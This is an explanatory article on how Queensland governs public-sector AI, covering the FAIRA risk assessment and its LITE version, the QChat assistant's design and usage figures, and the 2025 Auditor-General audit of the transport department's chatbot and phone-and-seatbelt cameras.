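# Artificial intelligence policy in Queensland: rules for state agencies, the QChat assistant and the 2025 audit

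## What a Queensland agency must do before and while it uses AI

The Australian state of Queensland has its own public service, which runs the state's public schools, hospitals, police and main roads. It sets its own rules for how that service uses artificial intelligence (AI). Since September 2024, those rules have required state agencies to set up governance for AI and to assess the risks of the AI systems they use. These agencies are government departments and those statutory bodies (public bodies created by an act of parliament) that the state's AI policy covers.

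The Department of Customer Services, Open Data and Small and Family Business (CDSB) writes the policy and built QChat, a chat assistant for public servants. An agency that uses an AI system remains responsible for it and for any decision made with its help.

The AI systems that agencies use vary a good deal. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes several that agencies were trialling that year. The police had QFACE, which uses facial recognition to cross-check images of possible offenders. The Department of Education had Corella, a generative AI tool (one that produces new text or images) for creating learning experiences for students. Queensland Health was testing speech recognition that writes up conversations between clinicians and patients. A false match in QFACE could put an innocent person under suspicion, and a speech recognition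 error could end up in a patient's medical record, so one set of rules for all of these systems has to be fairly general.

The ethical content of that rulebook comes from Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the federal government published in November 2019. The eight principles are voluntary in themselves. Under them, AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment; respect human rights, diversity and autonomy; avoid unfair discrimination; protect privacy and data; and work reliably for their intended purpose. People should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them and have a timely way to challenge it, and identifiable humans should be accountable for the outcome.

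### From guideline to mandate

Queensland's first document of its own was an advisory guideline on generative AI, published in August 2023 according to the Queensland Audit Office's timeline. In June 2024 Australia's governments released a national framework for the assurance of AI in government, which Queensland signed. It explains how to put the eight principles into practice. Queensland's AI governance policy followed in September 2024. CDSB issued version 2.0.0 of the policy in August 2026, together with a shorter risk form for low-risk trials.

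The Queensland Government's 2023 guideline still matters because it covers what an individual employee may type into a chat window. Under the guideline, employees should keep official and personal information out of any generative AI product their department has not approved, and they are responsible for any AI-generated content they use. In one example, a policy officer may use ChatGPT to summarise published research reports but may not paste in a discussion paper that is going to Cabinet, because OpenAI would keep a record of it, possibly outside Australia. Some of the guideline is out of date, since its examples describe a version of ChatGPT with no information after September 2021. Agencies do not have to follow the guideline, but they must follow the privacy, records and security rules behind it.

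### The two requirements

The current mandate, the Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2026), contains two requirements:

- An agency must establish governance arrangements for AI "with regard to" ISO 38507, an international standard on governing an organisation that uses AI.
- An agency must align to the AI Ethics Principles by applying the Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment (FAIRA), a structured form, across the life of an AI system. As evidence it must prepare a FAIRA or an "agreed equivalent". For low-risk trials, proofs of concept and explorations it may prepare the shorter FAIRA LITE.

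The policy binds all departments. It also binds accountable officers and statutory bodies under the state's Financial and Performance Management Standard 2019, in the context of internal controls, financial information systems and risk management. It does not list local councils or government-owned corporations.

Much of what surrounds the two requirements is only guidance. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* (2026) is labelled "non-mandated", and guidelines in this family of policies are for information. An agency must produce a FAIRA or an equivalent, but the advice on when to start it, whom to consult and when to redo it has little binding force of its own. The guideline carries slightly more weight for an agency that opts for FAIRA LITE, because the policy permits that form "in line with the guideline".

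The risk requirement is stricter than it was in version 1 of the Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2024). Version 1 required agencies to use a consistent, evidence-based process that incorporated an ethical framework, but let them choose both the process and the framework. It mentioned the FAIRA only under "advice". Version 2.0.0 specifies which form and principles agencies must use.

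The governance requirement, by contrast, seems to have loosened. Version 1, from 2024, called for arrangements "based on" ISO 38507, while the present version requires agencies to have regard to the standard. Neither version explains its wording, but on an ordinary reading the first means following the standard and the second means considering it, with freedom to depart from it. The Queensland Audit Office had described Queensland as the first Australian jurisdiction to mandate compliance with ISO 38507, which fits the 2024 wording better than the present one.

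### What ISO 38507 means for an agency's leaders

The international standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) is written for an organisation's governing body, not its technicians. In a company, that would be the board. A government department has no board of directors, so the nearest equivalent is probably its chief executive and senior executive committee.

The central rule is that the governing body remains accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability. Leaders should take responsibility for the use of AI and not attribute it to the system. They can let managers choose particular tools, but they have to guide them, which requires a general understanding of AI. They should decide how much risk from AI the organisation will accept, and be willing to change or abandon a project.

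Old controls may fail when software takes over a task. The standard illustrates this with an instruction to defer credit repayment "until after the holidays": a colleague would understand it in context, but it is too imprecise for an AI system to execute correctly. Leaders should therefore review four kinds of activity:

- direction, through policy, strategy, money and codes of ethics;
- oversight, through assessment and monitoring of the AI in use;
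- evaluation of threats, results and past decisions;
- reporting, so that stakeholders can see that somebody accountable is governing the AI.

They should also check their own competence, and may need to review AI more often or strengthen a subcommittee on risk, audit or ethics. A Queensland agency does not have to create a new committee to do this. Under the state policy, AI governance should fit the structures an agency already has for technology, risk or information security.

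### The FAIRA, step by step

An agency first decides whether it is dealing with AI, which the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* (2024) defines broadly. A technology counts if it meets the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which describes AI roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It also counts if the vendor describes it as AI, or if users or the public believe that it is, so a team can avoid a long argument about definitions.

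The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) calls for technical staff, policy staff, subject specialists, operational experts and accountable officers to fill in the form together in a series of workshops. For each of twelve "domains" of risk, from human rights and public records to procurement and corruption, it lists the official or office to consult. If the team cannot answer a question, for instance if a vendor does not disclose what data it trained a model on, the team should flag the gap to the decision-maker.

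**Part A** describes the system and its setting in nine tables. They cover the software, how people interact with it, its inputs, its outputs, the people it affects, its design, the sector it operates in, wider governance, and monitoring. Some questions are technical, such as those about the source and quality of the data. Others concern power over people, including what decisions the AI addresses, whether it can turn a decision into action without a human, who is accountable, and how those affected will find out.

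In **Part B**, the team works through the eight AI Ethics Principles one at a time. For each, it writes down the benefits that align with the principle, the risks, and what would reduce those risks. Under contestability, for example, it has to explain how a person could challenge the system's operation.

**Part C** lists controls for agencies to choose from and does not need to be filled in. The controls are arranged in a grid of five staff groups (executive, management, technical, policy and engagement) by five kinds of action, such as training or monitoring. Executives might create an AI oversight committee, managers might write monitoring and feedback into a vendor's contract, and technical staff might trial a limited preview before a wider release.

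The team takes the risks it identifies with the 2024 form into the agency's ordinary risk process, where staff rate each one by likelihood and consequence, give it an owner, and decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept it. The form itself gives no score or verdict, so a badly conceived system can have a complete and honest FAIRA. The form does make it harder for the person who approves the system to say later that nobody had mentioned the problem.

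An agency should start a FAIRA as early as possible, update it as the system changes, and start a new one if it uses the system for a different purpose or in a different context.

### FAIRA LITE

Some agencies had told the auditors that the full form was too complex for low-risk systems, and FAIRA LITE is a simpler alternative. The LITE form, headed *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (Queensland Government, 2026), uses its name as an acronym for four conditions. The use must be Limited in time, data, people and influence on decisions, the participants must be Informed about AI, the system must be Tested before any wider release, and the use must Exclude high risk.

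Part A of the shorter form is a suitability test of ten questions, to which the answer is yes, no or maybe. Does the system:

- potentially expose sensitive, commercial or protected data to people without authority to see it?
- affect human rights, employees' jobs or vulnerable people?
- operate in a setting with a high risk of harm, such as health, education or law enforcement?
- face the public?
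- serve the whole of government?
- make government decisions without human oversight?
- turn decisions into action without direct human intervention?
- send output elsewhere, even to another team, before a human has checked it?
- produce output involving data that the law regulates?
- contribute directly to independent action with a legally regulated effect?

If the team answers "yes" or "maybe" to any question, it cannot use the form and must complete the full FAIRA. Including "maybe" is sensible, since the people answering usually want the trial to go ahead.

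If every answer is no, the team moves to Part B and makes its case to a decision-maker in free text. The team describes the system, names an accountable officer and the stakeholders, and justifies the cost. It explains how any government data will stay secure, private and inside Australia, and why the trial will leave no irreversible changes in the agency's data or decisions. It gives evidence that participants know enough about AI, and sets out how it will test the tool and report the results. The sample answer in the form describes a three-month, $30,000 trial in which a team of four uses AI to simplify the language in government documents.

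FAIRA LITE covers trials only, and once an agency deploys a system, the full FAIRA applies. If a high-risk trigger appears during a trial, the agency must reassess the trial with the full FAIRA. The agency needs to update either form after a significant change to the system, its users, the decisions it informs, or the law, or after significant feedback from stakeholders. System changes include a new underlying model, so a supplier's upgrade alone can require the agency to update its form.

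### An invented example: grant applications

In an invented example, a department that funds community groups wants software to summarise the long applications it receives. It plans a three-month trial with four assessors, outside any live funding round, so that no summary can affect who gets money.

Most of the ten answers are plainly no, but the question about regulated data is harder. Real applications contain names, contact details and perhaps health information about the people a group serves, all of which the state's Information Privacy Act covers. The form is inconsistent here. Its introduction excludes output involving regulated data "without legal review", while the question in Part A has no such qualification. A cautious team would either go straight to the full FAIRA or run the trial on mock applications. Mock applications keep the shorter form available, but they tend to be tidier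 than real ones, so a tool that copes with them may not cope with real ones.

If the trial goes well, the department might want summaries in its next round. The software would be the same, but this would be deployed use, so the department would need a FAIRA, which could use the trial's results. Somebody might then propose that the tool also rank the applications.

| | Trial of summaries | Summaries in a live round | Ranking in a live round |
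|---|---|---|---|
| Form | FAIRA LITE | FAIRA | New FAIRA |
| Data | Mock applications | Real applications | Real applications, perhaps past funding decisions |
| Decision the AI addresses | None | None directly; assessors read and score every application | Recommends who should get money |
| People affected | Four assessors | Assessors, and applicants if a summary omits something | Every applicant |
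| Way to challenge it | Not needed | Correction of a wrong summary | Review of a low rank by a person |

Ranking is a different purpose, which by itself calls for a new FAIRA. It also brings the tool into administrative decision-making. The federal ombudsman's guide, on which the FAIRA guideline relies, treats recommending a decision as one way an automated system can take part in it, even if an official signs the decision. In its answers on fairness, the team must now address whether the tool favours well-written applications over deserving ones, or repeats the preferences of earlier panels.

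A department's paperwork could most easily mislead about human oversight. Assessors are overseeing the tool if they read all 300 applications and treat its ranking as a second opinion. If they read only the top 40, the tool has in effect rejected the other 260, and reporting human oversight would be misleading because a person only signed off on those rejections.

The Department of Transport and Main Roads (TMR) has a pipeline of AI uses that includes ranking CVs, according to iTnews' *Queensland TMR senior leaders driving AI*. FAIRA LITE would be a poor fit for that use because effects on employment are among its high-risk triggers.

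### Privacy, and the products agencies may not use

The 2026 policy lists four other assessments that a FAIRA may inform but does not replace: privacy impact assessments, information security threat and risk assessments, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and human rights impact assessments.

In *From the Information Commissioner* (Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland, 2025), the state's Information Commissioner, Joanne Kummrow, acknowledged that Queensland privacy law does not require a privacy impact assessment. But it is the first thing her office will ask an agency about, and she wrote that her office commonly sees agencies adopt new technology, including AI, without one. She also said agencies should not use AI models that train on the personal information they hold, because this would breach the state's privacy principles unless an exemption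 applies. She did not advise agencies against using AI altogether.

The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland gives more detailed advice in *Microsoft Copilot and the privacy risks of using generative AI*, current as at July 2025, which also covers other generative tools. Its most important point is that an agency collects personal information when it has AI infer something new about a person. If the grants tool inferred that an applicant's treasurer was in financial trouble, the department would have collected that claim, whether or not it was true. The department would need a proper purpose for having the claim and would have to take reasonable steps to check its accuracy, and the treasurer would have rights to access and correct it. An agency remains responsible for a privacy breach even if the software caused it.

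Nearly all of these rules concern process, and an agency that follows the process may use any AI product it chooses. Products from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek are an exception. In February 2025, following a federal direction, the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) prohibited them on government systems and devices. The state has since repealed that policy and moved the ban into its *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), which also bans TikTok and products from the security firm Kaspersky. Agencies must find and remove the listed products and block access to them. An agency's accountable officer may still authorise a legitimate business use after a risk assessment in consultation with the agency's chief information security officer. On personal devices that staff use for government work, avoiding the products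 is strongly recommended but not required.

### Where the AI policy leaves room

The phrase "agreed equivalent" gives agencies more leeway than anything else in the 2026 policy, which does not specify who has to agree or what makes another assessment equivalent. Judging by a Queensland Government template from 2024, an agency that preferred its own framework under version 1 explained in writing how it aligned with the state policy and the national framework. The template has a line for the person who prepared it but none for an approver. Allowing alternatives makes sense, since a hospital may already have a more thorough assessment for clinical software than the FAIRA. But without a stated test for equivalence, outsiders cannot tell a thorough alternative from a superficial one. The policy also sets no date by which an agency must have assessed the systems it was already running.

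Reporting might catch weak assessments, but the public cannot see how it works. Agencies report under the ICT profiling standard, which the policy marks as open only to Queensland Government employees. The FAIRA guideline says the annual return includes AI use, but in September 2025 the Queensland Audit Office found that the state's reporting process did not yet capture AI systems or their risks because CDSB had not finalised the requirements.

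The policy also does not require a public register of AI systems or the publication of completed FAIRAs. The 2024 guideline let agencies submit finished assessments for a government website of digital tools and resources, but the revised guideline's list of reporting routes omits this option. A resident who wants to know whether an agency used AI on their application must rely largely on what the agency chooses to disclose, or on a formal request for information.

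Some agencies do disclose information about their AI use. The Queensland Fire Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, last updated in March 2026, follows a federal policy that does not apply to the department. It identifies the chief information officer as the accountable official, confirms that the department uses the FAIRA, and rules out automated decision-making. It names only one AI system, QChat, and does not include the FAIRA assessment itself.

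## How QChat works and how an agency should run it

Queensland Government employees use QChat to draft briefing notes, summarise documents, brainstorm, and write or review code. CDSB built the interface and some of its safeguards. QChat uses a language model from OpenAI, which the government accesses through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that gives organisations private access to OpenAI's models.

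### Why the state built its own assistant

The journalist Brandon How reported in *Qld rolls out purpose-built AI tool amid Copilot concerns* that early worries about data security in off-the-shelf generative AI prompted the government to pursue its own chatbot. The 2023 guideline also limited what staff could enter into a public chatbot, so they had few uses for one at work. Crown Law, the state government's legal office, wrote in *New guidance for using generative AI products and services* that the government was already planning an internal tool in a "safe, secure and managed environment".

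The state also wanted to "test and learn", as Nathan Bines, the executive director for data and information services, said in iTnews' *QLD, SA governments back Azure OpenAI service in early GenAI experiments*. iTnews' *State of IT 2023* (2023) noted that a central tool would let agencies track how and why their staff used generative AI. Agencies could hardly do that while staff used ChatGPT in a browser. Bines's team also designed the front end so that another supplier's model could replace OpenAI's later.

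### Rollout, models and the position in late 2026

A few departments began using QChat in a private preview in late 2023. The Queensland Audit Office dates its start to 23 February 2024, and How counted half a dozen departments within weeks of its launch. The wider rollout seems to have come around the middle of 2024, since a May 2025 iTnews article, *Qld government scales up generative AI usage*, placed it almost a year earlier. By May 2025, more than 14,000 people in 18 agencies were using QChat.

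QChat first ran on GPT-4. At some point the state moved it to GPT-4 Turbo, the model named on the Queensland Government's undated *About QChat* page. In mid-April 2025 the state moved it to GPT-4o, about 11 months after OpenAI released that model. This seems to be the latest change the government has made public. CDSB adopts newer models from Azure OpenAI once it has tested them, so QChat may well run on a different model by December 2026.

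Public user numbers are just as old. In June 2026 the industry body AIIA (2026) was still quoting figures from May 2025, although the auditors had published a higher count in September 2025. In 2026 the Queensland Government's *QChat support* page listed support contacts for about 20 departments and government services, 23 statutory bodies and two councils (Maranoa and Toowoomba). This list gives a better idea of QChat's reach, but not of how many people use it. The AI governance policy does not list councils, so those two can apparently use QChat without having to assess it as state agencies must.

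### One prompt, from keyboard to dashboard

For example, an officer might upload a draft briefing note about a bridge repair and ask for a one-page summary addressed to the right minister. QChat copies the note, or text from it, into a temporary index, along with numerical representations of the text that it uses to supply relevant passages to the model. It cannot access private drives or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, so it cannot detect whether the note contradicts an earlier one in the same folder.

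The request then passes through four layers of safeguards. The first is Microsoft's built-in safety measures, which reduce harmful or biased output. These are general and not tailored to the officer's department.

CDSB's safety prompts apply to every agency and help block harmful or risky content, such as instructions for making weapons or advice on harassing someone. These prompts are probably standing instructions that the model processes along with the officer's request. Models do not follow instructions perfectly, and some experts have shown that carefully worded requests can get past such safeguards.

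CDSB's "contextual responses" help keep answers relevant and in the Queensland Government's tone, but they don't make the answers more accurate. A wrong answer may be harder to spot when it is fluent and reads like departmental writing.

The agency controls the last layer, its entity prompts, which adjust QChat's answers to the needs of its staff. Entity prompts can supply facts that the model lacks, such as the name of a new minister after a cabinet reshuffle. Without that name, the model might address a summary to the previous minister. The prompts cover only what the agency includes, and the agency has to keep them current. TMR had not configured any entity prompts when the auditors examined its use of QChat.

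These layers are weak against a careless user. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told a parliamentary committee that QChat has some controls against uploading protected information, but that staff can still put it into a prompt by accident. He also said that QChat needs retesting when the underlying model changes.

QChat logs conversations, and CDSB gives each agency a dashboard of user activity with summaries of conversation types. For example, the dashboard could show a manager that many staff were asking for legal advice, but only after they had done so. The summaries would probably not reveal that someone had entered a client's name in an ordinary request for a letter. CDSB also logs content safety data, which it had not shared with agencies at the time of the 2025 audit.

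QChat deletes the uploaded note and its index when the conversation ends, but keeps the conversation for at least six months. A reviewer could therefore read the summary later but not check it against the note, unless the officer or agency had saved a copy.

### What an agency has to do

The Queensland Government's *QChat agency onboarding* page covers the early steps, and the terms of use and the audit supply the rest:

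1. The agency asks the state's AI unit, now part of CDSB, for a kick-off meeting, where the unit explains the process and provides assurance documents.
2. It sets up a working group to identify risks and completes a "Responsible use of QChat" planner. The planner turns the agency's intended uses into local guidelines, including situations in which staff should avoid QChat.
3. It completes a FAIRA and a privacy impact assessment, then decides how to treat the risks.
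4. It makes an agreement with CDSB that divides responsibilities between them.
5. It gives named staff access through Microsoft Entra ID, the login system, and manages their passwords and multi-factor authentication.
6. It writes its entity prompts.
7. It trains its staff. The QChat team does not formally train ordinary users, but will train an agency's implementation team to do so.
8. It monitors use through the dashboard, which in practice means that somebody has to look at it regularly and know what to do about a worrying pattern.

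The onboarding page recommends a FAIRA only for high-risk implementations, but this advice predates the 2026 policy and is now out of date. Crown Law's *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy* pointed out that the 2024 policy did not explicitly address QChat, but the auditors treated QChat like any other AI system.

Each time CDSB upgrades a QChat model, every participating agency should in principle review its FAIRA. A central assessment that each agency could adapt would avoid much repeated work. CDSB already assesses some widely used tools centrally, including Microsoft's Copilot.

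### What users must do, and what they may enter

The Queensland Government's *QChat Terms and Conditions of use* make each user responsible for their inputs and for any use of the outputs, and limit the state's liability to $100. Staff may use QChat only for official work. They must put a security label on every conversation and review any output before using or disclosing it. They must not use QChat to make a decision that the law requires a human to make. If a conversation produces content with ongoing business or legal value, the user must keep a record of it.

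Early official accounts differed on what staff could enter into QChat. Bines said in 2023 that they could upload briefing notes because no data was leaving the government's environment. Hall's Crown Law presentation, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which predates the AI policy's release, described QChat as intended only for publicly accessible information.

The later rule is closer to Bines's account. Staff may enter information classified OFFICIAL or SENSITIVE, but nothing marked PROTECTED or higher, so whether a briefing note may go in depends on its classification. For personal information, the terms also require any necessary consent from the person concerned, and the Queensland Government's safety advice for QChat users is always to anonymise names, email addresses and phone numbers. A complaint file marked SENSITIVE could therefore meet the classification rule but still breach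 the restrictions on personal information.

The location of QChat's processing is less clear. South Australia's 2023 guidelines warned that Azure OpenAI was not yet available in the Australian region, and that Microsoft kept inputs for 30 days to detect abuse. Bines's "our environment" may therefore have meant the state's private space in Microsoft's cloud, wherever the computers were. Sandy Bolton, a member of the state parliament, published a reply from the responsible minister in *Government use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The reply said that agencies must not store or process personal information offshore, but it concerned agencies in general and did not give a location for QChat.

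QChat does not use staff prompts to retrain its model, but its terms allow the government to use conversations to improve QChat or other state systems.

### What the usage figures show

The most recent official figures cover the period from QChat's start to 30 June 2025. The audit office published the first three rows below, and the last two come from dividing those figures.

| 23 February 2024 to 30 June 2025 | All agencies | TMR |
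|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 383,000 | 72,000 |
| Active users | 18,950 | 3,020 |
| Users per day | 715 | 135 |
| Conversations per user | about 20 | about 24 |
| Share of users active on a given day | 3.8% | 4.5% |

Twenty conversations in 16 months is light use. These averages understate how much established users relied on QChat, because many people joined partway through, but even if the typical user had joined at the halfway point, 20 conversations would come to about one every 12 days. People also seem to have opened QChat mostly for a single task. On days they used it, they averaged about 1.1 conversations if the daily figure includes weekends, and about 1.6 if it covers only working days.

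None of this measures benefit, because a conversation that produced a good brief in two minutes counts the same as one that produced a wrong answer and took an hour to correct. When a committee member asked in October 2025 whether QChat was creating efficiencies, the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, replied, "I do not know the answer to that yet." She plans to audit the benefits of AI. CDSB was evaluating QChat's performance and its users' experience in May 2025, but does not seem to have published the results.

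### QChat or Copilot

Agencies can also buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. iTnews reported that TMR was using Copilot widely in 2026 to help manage its $10 billion budget, including submissions to ministers. The department had also used it to write the ethical assessment for a new business platform from the software company SAP.

The main argument for QChat is that it gives the state more control. CDSB chooses the model, writes the safety prompts, sets how long conversations last and can see how the whole public service uses the tool. It also kept QChat from accessing agencies' stored files. Copilot can draw on files its user can open, which makes it more useful, but an agency with loose file permissions may expose documents that staff had never thought to look for. The state's control is limited, though, because Microsoft still supplies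 the cloud service and the first layer of safety.

In exchange, the state has to maintain the product itself, and the 11-month wait for GPT-4o suggests that it can be slow to do so. CDSB promises only reasonable efforts to keep QChat available from 8:30am to 5pm on Brisbane business days, which suits an office better than a hospital ward or a police station. The cost is hard to judge from outside because none of CDSB's budget highlights or performance measures for 2026–27 in Queensland Treasury's *Service Delivery Statements* (2026) concerns QChat.

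Most evidence about time saved comes from trials of Copilot. In a British trial, 20,000 government employees saved an average of 26 minutes a day (Horton, 2025, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The UK Government surveyed participants and held sessions to gather their experiences, so the figure depends on their own estimates. Australia's federal government gave Copilot to more than 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024. Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial* reports a saving of around an hour a day on tasks such as summarising and searching. But checking and editing the output cancelled part of the gain, and up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to activities, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

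A break-even figure is more useful for choosing between QChat and Copilot. The federal Treasury estimated that a Copilot licence pays for itself if it frees 13 minutes a week of a mid-level officer's time for higher-value work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. Someone who used Copilot once a fortnight would have to save 26 minutes each time. Many of QChat's users up to mid-2025 seem to have been occasional users, and a shared assistant without individual licences is probably better value for them. The case for Copilot is stronger for people who spend all day in email and spreadsheets, provided their agency has set its file permissions correctly.

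The federal government has since also chosen to run its own assistant. GovAI Chat, with an alpha trial scheduled for April 2026 and a beta for July, gives federal public servants access to several AI models in one place. Queensland designed QChat's front end to allow for a change of supplier, but every model it has publicly confirmed came from OpenAI.

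## What the 2025 audit tested, what it found and what followed

Rachel Vagg, the Auditor-General, tabled her audit in the state parliament on 24 September 2025, when the AI governance policy was a year old. She examined whether Queensland's public sector had policies and guidelines to manage the ethical risks of AI effectively. The auditors used "ethical risk" to mean the risk that an AI system is unfair, opaque, unsafe or intrusive, or that nobody is accountable for it.

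The Queensland Audit Office (QAO) first examined whether CDSB's policy was clear and evidence-based, whether CDSB understood how agencies were using AI, and whether it gave them enough help. It then examined how one agency, TMR, managed two systems, QChat and the Mobile Phone and Seatbelt Technology (MPST). MPST uses AI to screen images from roadside cameras for possible phone and seatbelt offences. A vendor owns and runs the cameras and the AI under a contract with TMR, and the Queensland Revenue Office, part of Treasury, decides whether to fine the driver.

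Darren Brown, the Assistant Auditor-General, told a Queensland Parliament briefing in October 2025 that the state had no complete register of AI, so the auditors looked for agencies where they could see it in use. He said they chose TMR because it had been running both systems for some time and lessons about QChat would be useful to other agencies. This was a sensible way to choose a case study, but the audit cannot show how common TMR's problems were across agencies.

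The auditors interviewed staff, read documents, analysed data on QChat and the cameras, and took advice from two outside experts. They assessed how well agencies managed the risks, not whether either system was ethical, so a bad finding about TMR's risk management is not evidence that the cameras treat drivers unfairly. Vagg told the committee that she had not examined the systems' code, and she left the benefits of AI to a later audit.

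### A sound policy with little information behind it

The auditors concluded that CDSB had designed an effective policy. Their criticisms of the FAIRA were mostly about guidance. CDSB had not told agencies how often to use the form, or whether to apply it to systems already running. Agencies could also substitute their own ethical framework, but had no advice on what it should contain.

More seriously, CDSB knew little about how agencies were using AI or what risks were emerging. It also had no formal plan for evaluating the policy, although the state's performance management framework requires regular evaluation. The verdict of "effective" therefore applies to the policy's design, because nobody had the information to judge its results. The auditors pointed out that CDSB already had a unit monitoring cyber security across government, so there was a precedent for central oversight of AI.

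### What was missing at TMR

TMR had no department-wide AI policy or governance arrangements, and had not checked its existing arrangements against ISO 38507. It had no inventory of the AI it was using or developing, and had not completed a full ethical risk assessment of either system.

The cameras were better governed than QChat. An oversight board, executive committees and working groups met regularly and recorded their decisions, and each risk had an owner. TMR's privacy impact assessments also covered some ethical questions, including discrimination and accountability. The auditors thought these arrangements were well suited to managing ethical risks, but TMR had never checked whether the arrangements covered all such risks.

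For QChat, TMR relied mainly on the safeguards CDSB had built. It did not use its dashboard for monitoring and had written no entity prompts. Few staff took the generative AI course it introduced in 2024. In August 2024, TMR's own security assessment recommended an AI policy, staff training and a process for handling breaches, but a year later TMR had not put all of these in place. CDSB was partly at fault because it had not shared its content safety data with agencies.

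The press focused on the chatbot. In *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards*, Everingham reported the audit as a criticism of QChat's rollout. The headline is a little unfair to CDSB, because TMR should have added most of the missing safeguards.

TMR accepted the recommendations. Its director-general, Sally Stannard, noted in her reply that the department had introduced both systems before CDSB issued the policy. Vagg acknowledged this at the briefing, but said TMR had not conducted full assessments in the 12 months the policy had been in place. TMR's point has some merit, since the auditors had found that CDSB gave no guidance on older systems. But it does not explain why TMR had not carried out some of its own security recommendations.

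### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The audit's camera figures cover 2024, when the program had nine portable devices and 12 fixed lanes. Each percentage below is a published figure divided by the one before it.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | about 5% |
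| Fines issued | 114,000 | about 83% |

There are more assessments than vehicles because the AI can assess the same photo for both phone and seatbelt offences. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

The AI cut the number of assessments that people had to check by 98.7%. It was much worse at identifying actual offences, since only about one in 24 of the cases it flagged ended in a fine. If the state had fined drivers based on the AI's flags alone, more than 95% of the fines would have lacked human reviewers' support.

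The AI's job is to discard images that are unlikely to show an offence, and it should pass on doubtful cases, so the high number of vendor reviews is less alarming than it sounds. According to the auditors, it allowed people to check more of the AI's output while its accuracy improved. The figures also suggest that reviewers did not simply approve what the AI flagged. The vendor's staff reviewed about 7,400 cases a day and passed on only one in 20. Two people at the Revenue Office then reviewed each remaining case, and the office issued no fine in about 23,000 of them.

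The figures do not include the number of offences the AI missed. It set aside about 205.7 million assessments, and if one in 10,000 of those contained an offence, it would have missed more than 20,000, equal to nearly a fifth of the fines issued. TMR checks weekly whether the AI's results agree with human assessments. Those checks could measure missed offences if they included a sample of the discarded images, but the auditors did not report whether they do. The auditors analysed TMR's accuracy calculation but did not publish an error rate.

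Errors can harm drivers through wrongful fines, as well as reduce road safety through missed offences. The published figures do not show how often wrongful fines happen either, because they do not list withdrawn fines or successful court challenges separately. They also do not show whether the AI flags some groups of drivers more often than others, which a full ethical risk assessment should cover.

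### Questions in parliament

The parliamentary committee that covers customer service questioned the auditors on 29 October 2025. Joan Pease asked about the use of AI in hardship grants after natural disasters, where the right answer may not be clear-cut. Vagg had not reviewed any such system. She said each AI system should have a FAIRA, each director-general was responsible for risk in their own department, and CDSB should check across government. She described herself as the "ultimate final checking point" and said she would rather agencies found their own problems first.

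The committee's chair, James Lister, said the cameras had caused problems for some of his constituents who had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt. They kept a doctor's letter in the car, which police officers had accepted for years. After the cameras arrived, they received infringement notices and learned that they now needed a new form. The AI may have read the images correctly, but drivers could no longer explain their situation to an officer at the roadside and had to contest the notice after it arrived. Vagg said that agencies should assess the effects on people whenever a process changes, and that the ability to challenge an outcome is part of an ethical risk assessment. She referred the details to TMR.

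Lister also worried that AI could arrive "by osmosis" inside other software, without anyone recognising a new risk. Vagg agreed that agencies and CDSB need to know about AI components as well as dedicated AI systems. Guerrero added that any system with an AI component needs an ethical risk assessment, which might also have to consider other systems that use that system's output. This is a large task, because an agency may acquire an AI feature through a routine update without buying anything.

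The briefing does not seem to have led to a committee report. Queensland Parliament's *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* records the referral and the briefing but lists no publications.

### The seven recommendations and what came of them

The three departments agreed to every recommendation addressed to them. CDSB's date of "Q4 2026" appears to mean April to June 2026, because the reply forms for TMR and Treasury asked for a quarter and a financial year, and Queensland's financial year runs from July to June. This reading fits the ministerial reply published by Sandy Bolton, which promised a response by 30 June 2026.

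| Recommendation | Promised action and date | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CDSB should clarify when to use the FAIRA, cater for lower-risk systems and set principles for alternatives | FAIRA LITE, a revised guideline and a mandate for one of the two forms, by June 2026 | Mostly done in August 2026, though agencies may still use an "agreed equivalent" |
| 2. CDSB should assess whether the policy works | Use the existing policy review process, by June 2026 | A revised policy, but apparently no published evaluation |
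| 3. CDSB should learn how agencies use AI and advise on higher-risk systems | Collect data through the mandatory forms, by June 2026 | The mandate exists; no published results found |
| 4. TMR should improve its AI governance, assurance and visibility | Central governance covering all its AI, by March 2027 | A published strategy; the deadline has not passed |
| 5. TMR should monitor QChat use and train staff | Monitoring and an education campaign by December 2025; a wider literacy campaign by September 2026 | No public confirmation found |
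| 6. CDSB should share QChat safety data with agencies | Add it to existing usage reports, by December 2025 | No public confirmation found |
| 7. All agencies should assess the ethical risks of their AI | TMR to complete FAIRAs for QChat and MPST by December 2025; CDSB to assess its own projects; Treasury already required a FAIRA for new AI products | No published FAIRA found for either audited system |

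CDSB therefore made its main changes about two months late, a small delay given that the policy now answers several of the auditors' criticisms. Its plan for the third recommendation looks weaker, because FAIRA forms will only give CDSB data on systems that agencies have assessed. The audit was also concerned about systems that nobody had recorded, and agencies will not complete forms for AI systems they do not know they have.

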